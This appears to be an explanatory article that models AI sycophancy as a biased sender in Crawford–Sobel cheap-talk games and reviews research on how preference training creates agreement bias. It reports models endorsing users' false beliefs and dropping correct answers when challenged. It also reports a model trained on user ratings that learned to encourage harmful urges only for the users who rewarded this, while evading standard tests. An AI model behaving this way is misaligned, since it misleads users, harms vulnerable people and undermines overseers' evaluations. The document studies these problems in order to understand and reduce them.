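# AI sycophancy as sender bias in models of strategic advice

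## Sender–receiver games and AI sycophancy

AI sycophancy is the tendency of AI assistants to agree with their users more than the evidence justifies. Economists have studied a related problem in human advisers for more than forty years. Their models, called sender–receiver games, describe an adviser who knows more than the person seeking advice and wants that person to act a little differently from what is best for them. The theory predicts how much of the adviser's knowledge reaches that person. A few researchers have begun applying it to language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

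*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) illustrates the problem with a question about intermittent fasting. One user asks what the evidence is and adds that the practice has a lot of scientific backing. The assistant agrees, calls the evidence encouraging and mentions benefits for weight and metabolism. Another user asks the same question but mentions having read that fasting is mostly a fad and does no more than ordinary dieting. The assistant agrees again and says that studies find no clear advantage over standard calorie restriction. Both replies carry the same caveat about long-term effects, and neither need contain a false sentence, but the two users come away with opposite impressions of the same evidence.

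That exchange is invented, but experiments have found the same pattern. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five assistants to comment on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions. The comments were more positive when the user claimed to like the passage or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it, although the passage stayed the same. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 participants which way they were leaning on a decision before they discussed it with a chatbot. Across 30 kinds of decision, the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning than if it opposed it.

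### What counts as sycophancy

For comparison with economic theory, sycophancy is usefully defined as moving an answer toward the user's stated or implied view further than the evidence warrants. The definition refers to evidence because a user's message can contain real information. A patient who mentions an allergy, for example, gives the adviser a good reason to change the advice. *Pander Score* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy, similarly counts a model's support for a factual claim as pandering only when it goes further toward the user's apparent stance than any new evidence from the user justifies.

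Sycophancy is fairly simple to measure when the truth is known. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, collect prompts that convey a false belief and measure how strongly a model's answers endorse it on average. The belief can be explicit or implied by the framing, as when someone asks why so-called experts lie about climate change.

Many requests for advice have no agreed right answer, so researchers compare a model's answers to different versions of the same question. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) first uses a neutral question to find which side a model takes on an everyday topic. It then repeats the question with the opposite preference attached but no new argument, and counts a reversal as sycophancy. Testing only one side can make a stable preference look like sycophancy. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model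 agreed 90% of the time with users who thought books better than movies, and disagreed about as often with users who held the reverse view, so it had a stable preference for books. On tea against coffee, the same model mostly agreed with whichever side the user took.

Cheng and Reshidi define sycophancy in a way that fits economic models directly. Suppose a user expects some quantity to be 40 and the model's own best estimate is 60. An answer of 50 is sycophantic because it is closer to the user's expectation than the model's estimate is, while an answer of 70 is an exaggeration because it is further away. This definition covers the substance of an answer and leaves out praise, warmth and emotional support, which many people also call sycophantic.

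### The elements of the game

The sender is the adviser, and the receiver is the person who gets the advice. The state, written θ, is the fact the sender knows more about. The receiver starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about how likely each value of the state is, and the prior's mean is μ. The sender learns the state and sends a message. The receiver reads the message, updates these beliefs and takes an action that affects them both.

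Economists call a message cheap talk when it is free to send, unverifiable by the receiver and not binding on anyone. An audited account is not cheap talk, because a dishonest seller could not produce the same document. A report is not cheap talk either if the adviser committed in advance to a rule for what to disclose. Wolitzky (2024) stresses in *Lecture 4* of an MIT graduate course that a sender who can commit in this way can bring about outcomes that a cheap-talk sender cannot.

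In an equilibrium, neither side gains by behaving differently. The sender chooses the best message given how the receiver will respond to each one. The receiver applies Bayes' rule to the sender's strategy to work out what the message reveals, then chooses the best action given that information. The receiver therefore knows that the sender is biased and allows for it.

Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's messages are unrelated to the state and the receiver ignores them. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior, because the sender can't influence a receiver who ignores all messages, and the receiver can't learn anything from messages unrelated to the state. When the two sides have identical interests, complete honesty is also an equilibrium. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases in between, where the two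 sides' interests only partly overlap.

### Why a biased sender cannot be fully honest

The best-known version of their model uses a state that can take any value from 0 to 1, all equally likely. The receiver wants the action a to equal θ. The sender wants it to equal θ + b, where b is the sender's bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal:

Receiver's payoff: −(a − θ)²

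Sender's payoff: −(a − θ − b)²

For example, let θ be the share of a client's savings that should go into stocks, and suppose the adviser earns a commission on stocks. A bias of b = 0.12 means that, whatever θ is, the adviser wants the client to put 12 percentage points more of those savings into stocks than is best for the client. The client knows the size of this bias.

Suppose the right share is 0.30 and the client takes the adviser's figures at face value. The adviser will say 0.42 and get the action they want. A client who expects this could subtract 0.12 from every figure, but then the adviser would say 0.54. The same problem arises with any set of messages that would let the client work out the right share exactly, because an adviser who knows it is 0.30 could send the message meant for 0.42. Full honesty is therefore not an equilibrium for any b above zero.

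The argument depends on small lies being available. Wolitzky gives an example with four possible states, 0, ¼, ½ and ¾, and a bias of 3/16. A sender in state 0 who claims ¼ misses their ideal by 1/16, whereas honesty would miss it by 3/16, so the sender lies. If the bias were below ⅛, even the smallest lie would miss the ideal by more than honesty would, and the sender would tell the truth. With a continuous state, there is always a lie small enough to benefit the sender.

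### Communication in intervals

Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender can still convey something by being vague. In every equilibrium the sender reports, in effect, only which of several intervals contains the state. Vagueness works because it rules out small lies. The sender can no longer nudge the receiver up by 0.12 and must choose among a few widely spaced actions, where the next one up is often too high even for a biased sender. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct proof of the same theorem.

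The positions of the intervals follow from one condition. Let the boundaries be 0 = t(0) < t(1) < … < t(N) = 1. A receiver who learns that the state lies between two boundaries will choose the midpoint, since all values in between are equally likely. Now consider a sender whose state falls exactly on the boundary t(i). This sender can name the interval below or the interval above, and has to be indifferent between them. Otherwise senders just to one side of the boundary would share the preference and misreport. Indifference means that the sender's ideal action, t(i) + b, lies halfway between the two midpoints:

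t(i) + b = ½ × [ (t(i−1) + t(i))/2 + (t(i) + t(i+1))/2 ]

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives the boundary rule:

t(i+1) = 2t(i) − t(i−1) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. A sender with an upward bias can be fairly precise about low states, where the claim runs against their interest, but has to stay vague when claiming that the state is high.

With b = 0.12, there is room for two intervals. The lower has length t(1) and the upper has length t(1) + 0.48. Their lengths must add up to 1, so the boundary is 0.26. The receiver chooses 0.13 after the low message and 0.63 after the high one. A sender in state 0.26 would like an action of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both of these actions. A sender in state 0.20 would like 0.32, which is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, and so truthfully reports "low". In state 0.30, the sender would like 0.42 and reports "high", so the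 client ends up with 63% in stocks when 30% would have been right.

The same arithmetic shows when communication breaks down. With N intervals, the lengths sum to 1 only if the shortest is [1 − 2bN(N−1)]/N, which must be positive. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest possible number of intervals for several biases: seven at b = 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. With two intervals, the boundary is at ½ − 2b, which reaches zero at b = ¼. From that point on, only babbling remains, and the receiver picks 0.5 whatever the sender says, even though both would still prefer a higher action in a higher state.

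Babbling is also possible at smaller biases, so we need a reason to expect the more informative outcome. Wolitzky attributes one test to Chen, Kartik and Sobel: an equilibrium passes if a sender in the lowest state would not want to prove that state, even if they could. At b = 0.12, this sender's ideal action is 0.12. Under babbling the receiver chooses 0.5, so the sender would much rather prove the state and get 0. With two intervals the receiver chooses 0.13, which is almost exactly what the sender wants, so the sender has no reason to prove the state. Only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes the test in this version of the game.

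Bias makes both sides worse off. Hasani Balyani and colleagues calculate the average losses at b = 0.12:

| What the sender conveys | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The exact state | 0 | 0.0144 |
| One of two intervals | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| Nothing (babbling) | 0.0833 | 0.0977 |

Before learning the state, the sender would gladly promise to be honest. But nobody would have reason to believe the promise, because the sender benefits from a small lie after learning the state.

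The receiver in this game loses precision but is not misled on average. The low message arrives 26% of the time and the high one 74% of the time, so the average action is 0.5, the same as the average state. This differs from the usual worry about sycophantic assistants, which is that people come away believing the wrong thing, because the model assumes that the receiver knows the bias and corrects for it.

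### Preference training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. They then turn it into an assistant, partly through preference training. The standard form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behavior.

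In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, which Shapira and colleagues analyze, the gap between two answers' reward scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one to the other. Equal scores imply a 50% chance, and a one-point lead implies about 73%. If raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's view, as studies of the comparison data suggest, a reward model that predicts their choices well will also score agreement highly.

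Real systems combine user approval with other training signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the factors the company considers when rating answers during training. A strong reward for correctness could therefore outweigh the reward for agreement.

### The proposed correspondence

A preference-trained assistant can be read as a biased sender under certain assumptions. The table matches each term of the model to a feature of the assistant and gives the assumption that each match needs.

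| In the game | With an AI assistant | What the match assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The language model | Its answers follow a consistent aim |
| Receiver | The user | The user interprets the answer and then decides |
| State (θ) | What the evidence supports | The model has better information than the user |
| Prior (mean μ) | The view the user states or implies | The prompt reveals what the user believes |
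| Message | The answer | The user does not verify it |
| Action | What the user then believes or does | The answer affects it |
| Bias (b) | A learned taste for agreement | Training produces a stable lean |

This is a hypothesis, and parts of it have precedents. Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models in the sender's position, but they wrote the bias into the prompt, so their experiment cannot show whether training creates one. Conlon and Schwardmann sketch a model in which sycophancy slants the information the assistant gives, and users who expect the slant decode it.

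Researchers disagree about who the sender is and whether it can commit. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue for cheap talk because a language model answers after seeing the relevant information and cannot bind itself to a verifiable policy. Cheng and Reshidi treat the company as the sender. They point out that a company cannot weigh each query as it arrives, but can decide during training how its model's answers will depend on the information the model receives. In the Crawford–Sobel model, a sender with b = 0.12 who could credibly commit to honesty would cut their average loss from 0.0496 to 0.0144. If training amounts to a commitment that users can observe, companies therefore have a reason to train honest assistants, and the vagueness the model predicts without commitment should not appear.

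The sender's bias is the part of the standard model that fits sycophancy least well. A constant bias b has the same direction for every receiver, so an adviser with a stake in fasting would promote it to both the enthusiast and the skeptic. The assistant in the fasting example moved the two users apart, which requires a bias whose direction depends on the receiver's prior. The standard game also gives sender and receiver the same prior, but the two fasting users started from different ones.

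A rival explanation requires no preference for agreement. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, the company only wants its assistant to look reliable, but answers can still lean toward the user's view if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones. Such an assistant could give the same two replies about fasting, and the explanation in the last row of the table would then be wrong.

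## How preference training creates a lean toward the user's view

A lean toward the user's view can arise when raters compare responses, when the reward model is trained on those comparisons, or when the assistant is trained to score well on the reward model. A lean that arises at one stage can grow or disappear at the next, so evidence about raters is not enough to predict how sycophantic the finished assistant will be.

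### What raters choose

The usual starting point is Sharma and colleagues' analysis of 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's stated beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen when the others stay the same.

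The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs held out from its training data, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. When an answer corrected a user's mistake, its truthfulness therefore raised its chance of winning, while its disagreement with the user lowered it.

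That regression gives one average effect for agreement, whether or not the user was right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the cases. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. For three datasets they then calculated how often the winning answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one:

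| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie in how agreeable the two answers were. The overall preference for agreement was small, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. This weakens the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn to supply it. However, a reward model may still learn to favor agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that this can happen even when a dataset rewards agreement for good reasons, because most of the claims in it are valid.

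The large figure for Chatbot Arena is the main exception. Users there vote between two answers, so a person who has misjudged a quarrel may be the one deciding whether the assistant should say so. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people who hold a misconception will favor an answer that repeats it. They also conjecture that using separate raters would weaken the bias. The table is only suggestive evidence for this, because the datasets also differ in their questions, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers.

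Raters can make mistakes even when they are judging answers to someone else's misconception. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and asked crowd workers to choose between a persuasive answer that endorsed the user's misconception and a correction that explained the error. The workers could not look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

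Language models now also do some of the rating, following written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favor sycophantic answers. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using criteria that either emphasized or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the criteria that emphasized the values than with those that suppressed them. Values picked at random moved agreement in both directions, so the result shows that poorly chosen criteria can increase inappropriate agreement, but not that AI judges increase it on average.

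### From comparisons to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues worked out when such choices produce a reward model that favors agreement. For a prompt that conveys a false belief, the agreement reward gap, Δ, is the average reward of answers that endorse the belief minus the average reward of answers that correct it.

The gap depends on how raters compare an endorsing answer with a correcting one. Let P be the probability that a rater prefers the endorsing answer in such a mixed pair. The mixed-pair bias statistic, B, is the average log-odds of that choice:

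B = average of ln[P / (1 − P)]

The average covers all the mixed pairs that the model could write before preference training, weighted by how likely it is to write them. A pair's log-odds are zero if raters split evenly, about +0.5 if the endorsing answer wins 62% of the time, and about −4.6 if it loses 99% of the time. If raters behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the log-odds in each pair equal the difference between the two answers' rewards. With unlimited data, B then equals Δ, and the reward model favors agreement exactly when B is positive.

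A reward model can score correction higher on average even when most raters prefer agreement. Suppose that 90% of the endorsing answers are mild, and that each beats a correction with 60% of raters. The other 10% endorse the belief so recklessly that 99% of raters prefer the correction. Endorsement wins about 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model will on average favor correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that this reversal remains possible however close endorsement's win rate is to 100%. We therefore cannot infer the sign of the reward gap from the margins in the table above, which count wins but do not measure how lopsided they were.

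Real raters may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, in which case B and Δ can have opposite signs. In one constructed case with four possible answers, B is +0.32, but the reward model that best fits the comparisons has a gap Δ of −0.07. A positive B still guarantees a positive Δ if B is large enough relative to the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

To measure how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user's view and 64 under instructions to correct it. Three public reward models then scored all 128. Under each reward model, the agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Correction scored higher on most prompts, but favoring the error on about a third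 of them is still a serious fault in a training signal.

Some of that gap may come from style, since instructions to support the user probably produced warmer and more assertive answers, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. The reward models also had at most 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones.

Some evidence comes from a commercial system. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, released in 2023, on their 266 misconceptions. It scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher in 45% of cases. These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers had used a similar reward model to pick each sycophantic answer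 from 4,096 attempts.

### From the reward gap to the model's answers

For the last stage, Shapira and colleagues study the standard objective: average reward minus the penalty for moving away from the base model, meaning the model as it was before this stage. If training maximizes this objective perfectly, the new probability of each answer y to a given prompt is

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(ηr(y))

Here π_base(y) is the answer's probability under the base model, r(y) is its reward, and η is the optimization pressure, which is higher when the penalty is weaker. The symbol ∝ means the products are rescaled to add up to 1. Training in this idealized form only reweights answers that the base model could already give.

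Suppose every agreeing answer has the same reward, and every correcting answer has a reward lower by Δ. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement, meaning the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of correcting, by exp(ηΔ). If the base model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, its odds of agreement are 0.25. With Δ = 0.5 and η = 2, training multiplies those odds by e, or about 2.72, which raises them to 0.68 and the agreement rate to about 40%. A reward gap of 0.5 corresponds to only 62% of raters choosing the agreeing answer, so in this example a moderate preference among raters doubles the rate of sycophancy.

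The same reward gap has very different effects depending on the starting point and the pressure:

| Agreement rate before training | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 29% | 40% | 65% |
| 50% | 62% | 73% | 88% |

In general, answers within each group have different rewards. Shapira and colleagues prove a formula that covers this case. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. Then

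change in agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(ηr)) / E[exp(ηr)]

The covariance and the average E are both over the base model's answers. Agreement therefore rises exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights exp(ηr). In the 20% example, with rewards of 0.5 and 0, the covariance is 0.275 and the average weight is 1.344. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives a rise of 20 percentage points, as before.

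For weak pressure the formula simplifies. If p is the base model's agreement rate, the change is approximately

η × p(1 − p) × Δ

Under weak pressure, agreement on a prompt rises if the average reward is higher for agreement than for correction. This mean-gap condition connects the raters' choices to the trained model's behavior. The factor p(1 − p), where p is the base model's probability of agreeing, is largest when the model agrees half the time and close to zero when it almost always agrees or almost always corrects the user.

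Strong pressure can reverse the direction, because exp(ηr) gives the few best answers far more weight than the rest. Suppose all agreeing answers have a reward of 1, while 5% of corrections are excellent and have a reward of 3 and the rest have 0. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.15. Starting from 20%, the agreement rate rises to 26% at η = 1 but falls to 8% at η = 2, where the excellent corrections get most of the weight. Strong pressure can also increase agreement when corrections have the higher average reward, if a few sycophantic answers have very high rewards.

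Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction with best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N therefore means more pressure toward high reward. They first divided prompts by the sign of the reward gap, using answers from other models. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning from human feedback than before it.

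A theory in which the sign varies by prompt also helps explain the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues reported earlier. When they used the Claude 2 reward model for best-of-N sampling from an earlier Claude model, the answers became less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased feedback on users' texts and repetition of their mistakes both increased. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must also have contributed.

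### Agreement without agreeable raters

Preference training can also make a model more sycophantic without a reward model. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, a language model with openly documented training stages. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then had a user object in one of 11 ways, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

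None of the training pairs showed an assistant giving in to an objection. For about half of them, the developers labeled every answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as preferred and every answer from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected. They did this without comparing the answers, because the large model generally writes better ones. But the large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in when a user objected. Training toward the large model's answers and away from the small model's apparently passed on that tendency along with the better quality.

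The strongest evidence comes from reversing the labels. When Blank and colleagues retrained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, the sycophancy rate was 35% with the original labels and 0.6% with the small model's answers labeled as preferred. Across 15 pairs of writers, the log-ratio of their sycophancy rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates. This log-ratio serves as Δ here because the reward that best explains such labels is the log-ratio of the probabilities that the two writers assign to an answer.

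The effect depends on how developers build the preference pairs. For Tülu 3, another openly documented model, an AI judge chose between answers from a varied pool of models, and sycophancy fell slightly at the same stage. Sycophancy in a trained assistant is therefore weak evidence that anyone preferred sycophantic answers.

### How the trained lean differs from a fixed bias

The bias b in the Crawford–Sobel game is a fixed preference that would not change with the sender's certainty about the state. A trained assistant's lean depends on the reward gap, the optimization pressure and the base model's uncertainty, which can each vary independently.

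The reward gap differs from prompt to prompt and often favors correction, so one assistant can lean toward the user's view on some questions and toward correcting it on others. The developer chooses the optimization pressure, so two companies could use the same reward model, train at η = 1 and η = 4, and get agreement rates of 29% and 65% in the example above. The base model's uncertainty also matters, because if it nearly always rejects a false belief, training has few agreeing answers to promote. Estimates of b from an assistant's answers would therefore differ between well-known and obscure facts, even with the same reward gap.

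The theory concerns how often the base model would agree in response to the user's actual message, including any challenge in it. The confidence an assistant expresses beforehand is different from uncertainty in this sense and may be a poor guide to it. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants abandoned correct answers when challenged, even after saying they were highly confident.

### Training on users' own feedback

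In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI reported that, besides flattering people, the new version validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

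Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

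This account fits the theory well. When training combines several rewards, the overall gap is the weighted sum of their separate gaps, so a small change in the weights can reverse its sign. Suppose the main signal has a gap of −0.3 and user ratings have a gap of +0.8. With weights of 80% and 20%, the overall gap is −0.08, and training reduces agreement with false beliefs. With weights of 70% and 30%, it is +0.03, and training increases that agreement. OpenAI has not published the actual weights or an experiment that isolates the effect of user ratings, and it said that changes to memory and fresher data may also have contributed.

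The checks before release missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the behavior was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. By then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

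Unlike a crowd worker, a user who rates an answer is usually the person whose view is at stake, and the model has just read that person's message. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training with separate raters can only find answers that work on raters in general. When users rate the answers they receive, training can find answers that suit each particular user.

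Williams and colleagues showed this by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model already tended to agree with them, and after training it agreed strongly with even the most extreme views. Other users described harmful urges, such as the urge to return to drug use, and gave the model good ratings for encouraging those urges. It began doing so within a few rounds of training.

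In a further experiment, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from hints in their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This selectivity makes the problem hard to detect. Scores on standard sycophancy tests often hardly changed even when all the training users rewarded bad behavior, and showed no difference when only 2% did.

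The users in these experiments were language models instructed to reward harmful answers in particular situations, so the results are weak evidence of how many real people would rate answers this way. They show that, when some people do, training can produce a lean that depends on who is asking.

An assistant can also learn about its user from stored information. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user's profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI said that memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

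### Length, confidence and agreement

Reward models have other biases, and some of them resemble the constant b much more closely. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a standard ranking at the time. It measured the effect of length on math problems by comparing each wrong answer with a short correct answer and a wordy correct one. An older model scored wordy answers too highly. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one, perhaps because their developers had tried to remove the original bias.

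To test how confidence affects reward models' scores, Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the phrase. When the correct answer included the phrase, the models' accuracy in picking it over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%.

A tendency to be brief or to sound sure is like a constant bias b because it does not depend on what the user believes, so a person who knows that an assistant overstates its confidence can discount everything it says. When training rewards agreement, the same answer can gain reward with one user and lose it with another, depending on what each believes.

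Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model judged correctly when the user expressed no view, added a suggestion from the user, and recorded how often the reward model favored the suggested answer. A reward model unaffected by the suggestion would favor that answer 0% of the time when the user was wrong and 100% of the time when the user was right.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
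|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The bias toward agreement was also harder to remove than the biases toward length and confidence. For each bias, Fein and colleagues looked for a single corresponding direction in a reward model's internal activity, then deleted it. This substantially reduced the length and confidence biases with little loss of general accuracy. For agreement, the deletion could not reduce support for wrong suggestions without also reducing support for right ones or causing other harm. This is understandable because agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues therefore propose penalizing agreement only on prompts that contain false beliefs, which requires knowing which beliefs are false.

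Even the simpler biases interact. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a penalty on long answers. The answers became shorter but also overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Neither the overconfidence nor the drop in accuracy occurred without the penalty. Training had shifted toward confidence, another feature that the reward model overvalued. A length penalty could in principle increase sycophancy in the same way if length and sycophancy are correlated.

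## Constant bias and bias toward the receiver's belief

Preference training can bias an assistant in different directions for different users, whereas Crawford and Sobel's sender is biased in the same direction for every receiver. Comparing three kinds of sender helps show how much this difference matters. All three know the state θ and differ only in the action they want the receiver to take.

A sender with a constant bias wants θ + b from every receiver. A sender with a fixed push wants θ + b from a receiver who favors a high answer and θ − b from one who favors a low answer. A sender who shades proportionally wants a weighted average of the truth and the receiver's prior mean, (1 − λ)θ + λμ. The shading weight λ runs from 0, for a sender who wants the receiver to act on the truth, to 1, for a sender who wants the receiver to keep acting on the prior.

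Suppose the evidence supports an estimate of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. A user who expects a value above 50 counts as favoring a high answer. The table gives the estimate each sender wants the user to adopt.

| Form of bias | User expects 40 | User expects 55 | User expects 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, b = 10 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Fixed push of 10 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Proportional shading, λ = 0.2 | 56 | 59 | 64 |

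In the last column, all three senders want an estimate above 60, toward the user's view, so the form of the bias can't be identified from that user alone. Shading and a fixed push can be told apart with the user who expects 55. The push goes past the evidence, away from what this user expects, which makes it an exaggeration by Cheng and Reshidi's definition. Shading always stops between the evidence and the user's view. A fixed push therefore suits questions on which people take sides, such as whether fasting works, while shading suits questions on which they expect a particular figure.

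A sender may shade its advice because it has mixed motives. Suppose it cares about accuracy but also wants to stay close to the user's view, as an employee might with an opinionated boss, and so minimizes (1 − λ)(a − θ)² + λ(a − μ)². Its best action is then a = (1 − λ)θ + λμ.

### A fixed push splits users apart

For any one user, a fixed push is a constant bias, so Crawford and Sobel's solution still applies. Let θ be the strength of the evidence for fasting, from 0 to 1, and let the push be 0.12. With an enthusiast, the boundary is at 0.26 and the estimate is 0.13 or 0.63, the same as for the adviser on commission. With a skeptic, the solution is mirrored, so the boundary is at 0.74 and the estimate is 0.37 or 0.87.

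If the truth lies between 0.26 and 0.74, which happens 48% of the time, the assistant tells the enthusiast that the evidence is strong and the skeptic that it is weak. The enthusiast then estimates the truth at 0.63 and the skeptic at 0.37, although both started from the same uniform prior and both allow for the assistant's bias. Unwelcome news gives each of them a more precise idea of the truth than welcome news does.

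### Solving the shading game

Proportional shading needs a new solution because the gap between what the sender and the receiver want now varies with the state. In this example, θ is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, so μ = 0, and a positive state means the truth is higher than the receiver expected. The receiver wants a = θ, the sender wants a = (1 − λ)θ, and each side's loss is the squared distance between a and the value it wants.

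Full honesty fails for the usual reason: if the receiver believed every report, a sender with λ = 0.2 in state 0.5 would report 0.4. The sender again reveals only which interval contains the state, and at each boundary t(i) the sender's ideal action lies halfway between the two neighboring midpoints:

(1 − λ)t(i) = ½ × [ (t(i−1) + t(i))/2 + (t(i) + t(i+1))/2 ]

Rearranging gives the boundary rule:

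t(i+1) = (2 − 4λ)t(i) − t(i−1)

To solve it, define an angle φ by cos φ = 1 − 2λ. The boundaries of an equilibrium with N intervals are then

t(i) = sin[(i − N/2)φ] / sin(Nφ/2), for i = 0, 1, …, N

This formula gives −1 at i = 0 and 1 at i = N, as it should. Each boundary must also be higher than the one before. The length of the interval from t(i) to t(i+1) is proportional to cos[(i + ½ − N/2)φ], which is smallest at the two ends of the scale. It is positive there only if (N − 1)φ/2 is less than π/2, so an equilibrium with N intervals requires

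N < 1 + π/φ

At λ = 0.2, φ is 0.927 radians and the limit is 4.39, so there can be up to four intervals:

| Intervals | Boundaries | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | −1, 1 | 0.3333 | 0.2133 |
| 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0633 |
| 3 | −1, −0.455, 0.455, 1 | 0.0448 | 0.0402 |
| 4 | −1, −0.833, 0, 0.833, 1 | 0.0486 | 0.0425 |

The receiver's loss is the residual variance, which is the average variance of the state after the message. If the receiver learned the exact state, the receiver's loss would be 0 and the sender's would be 0.0133.

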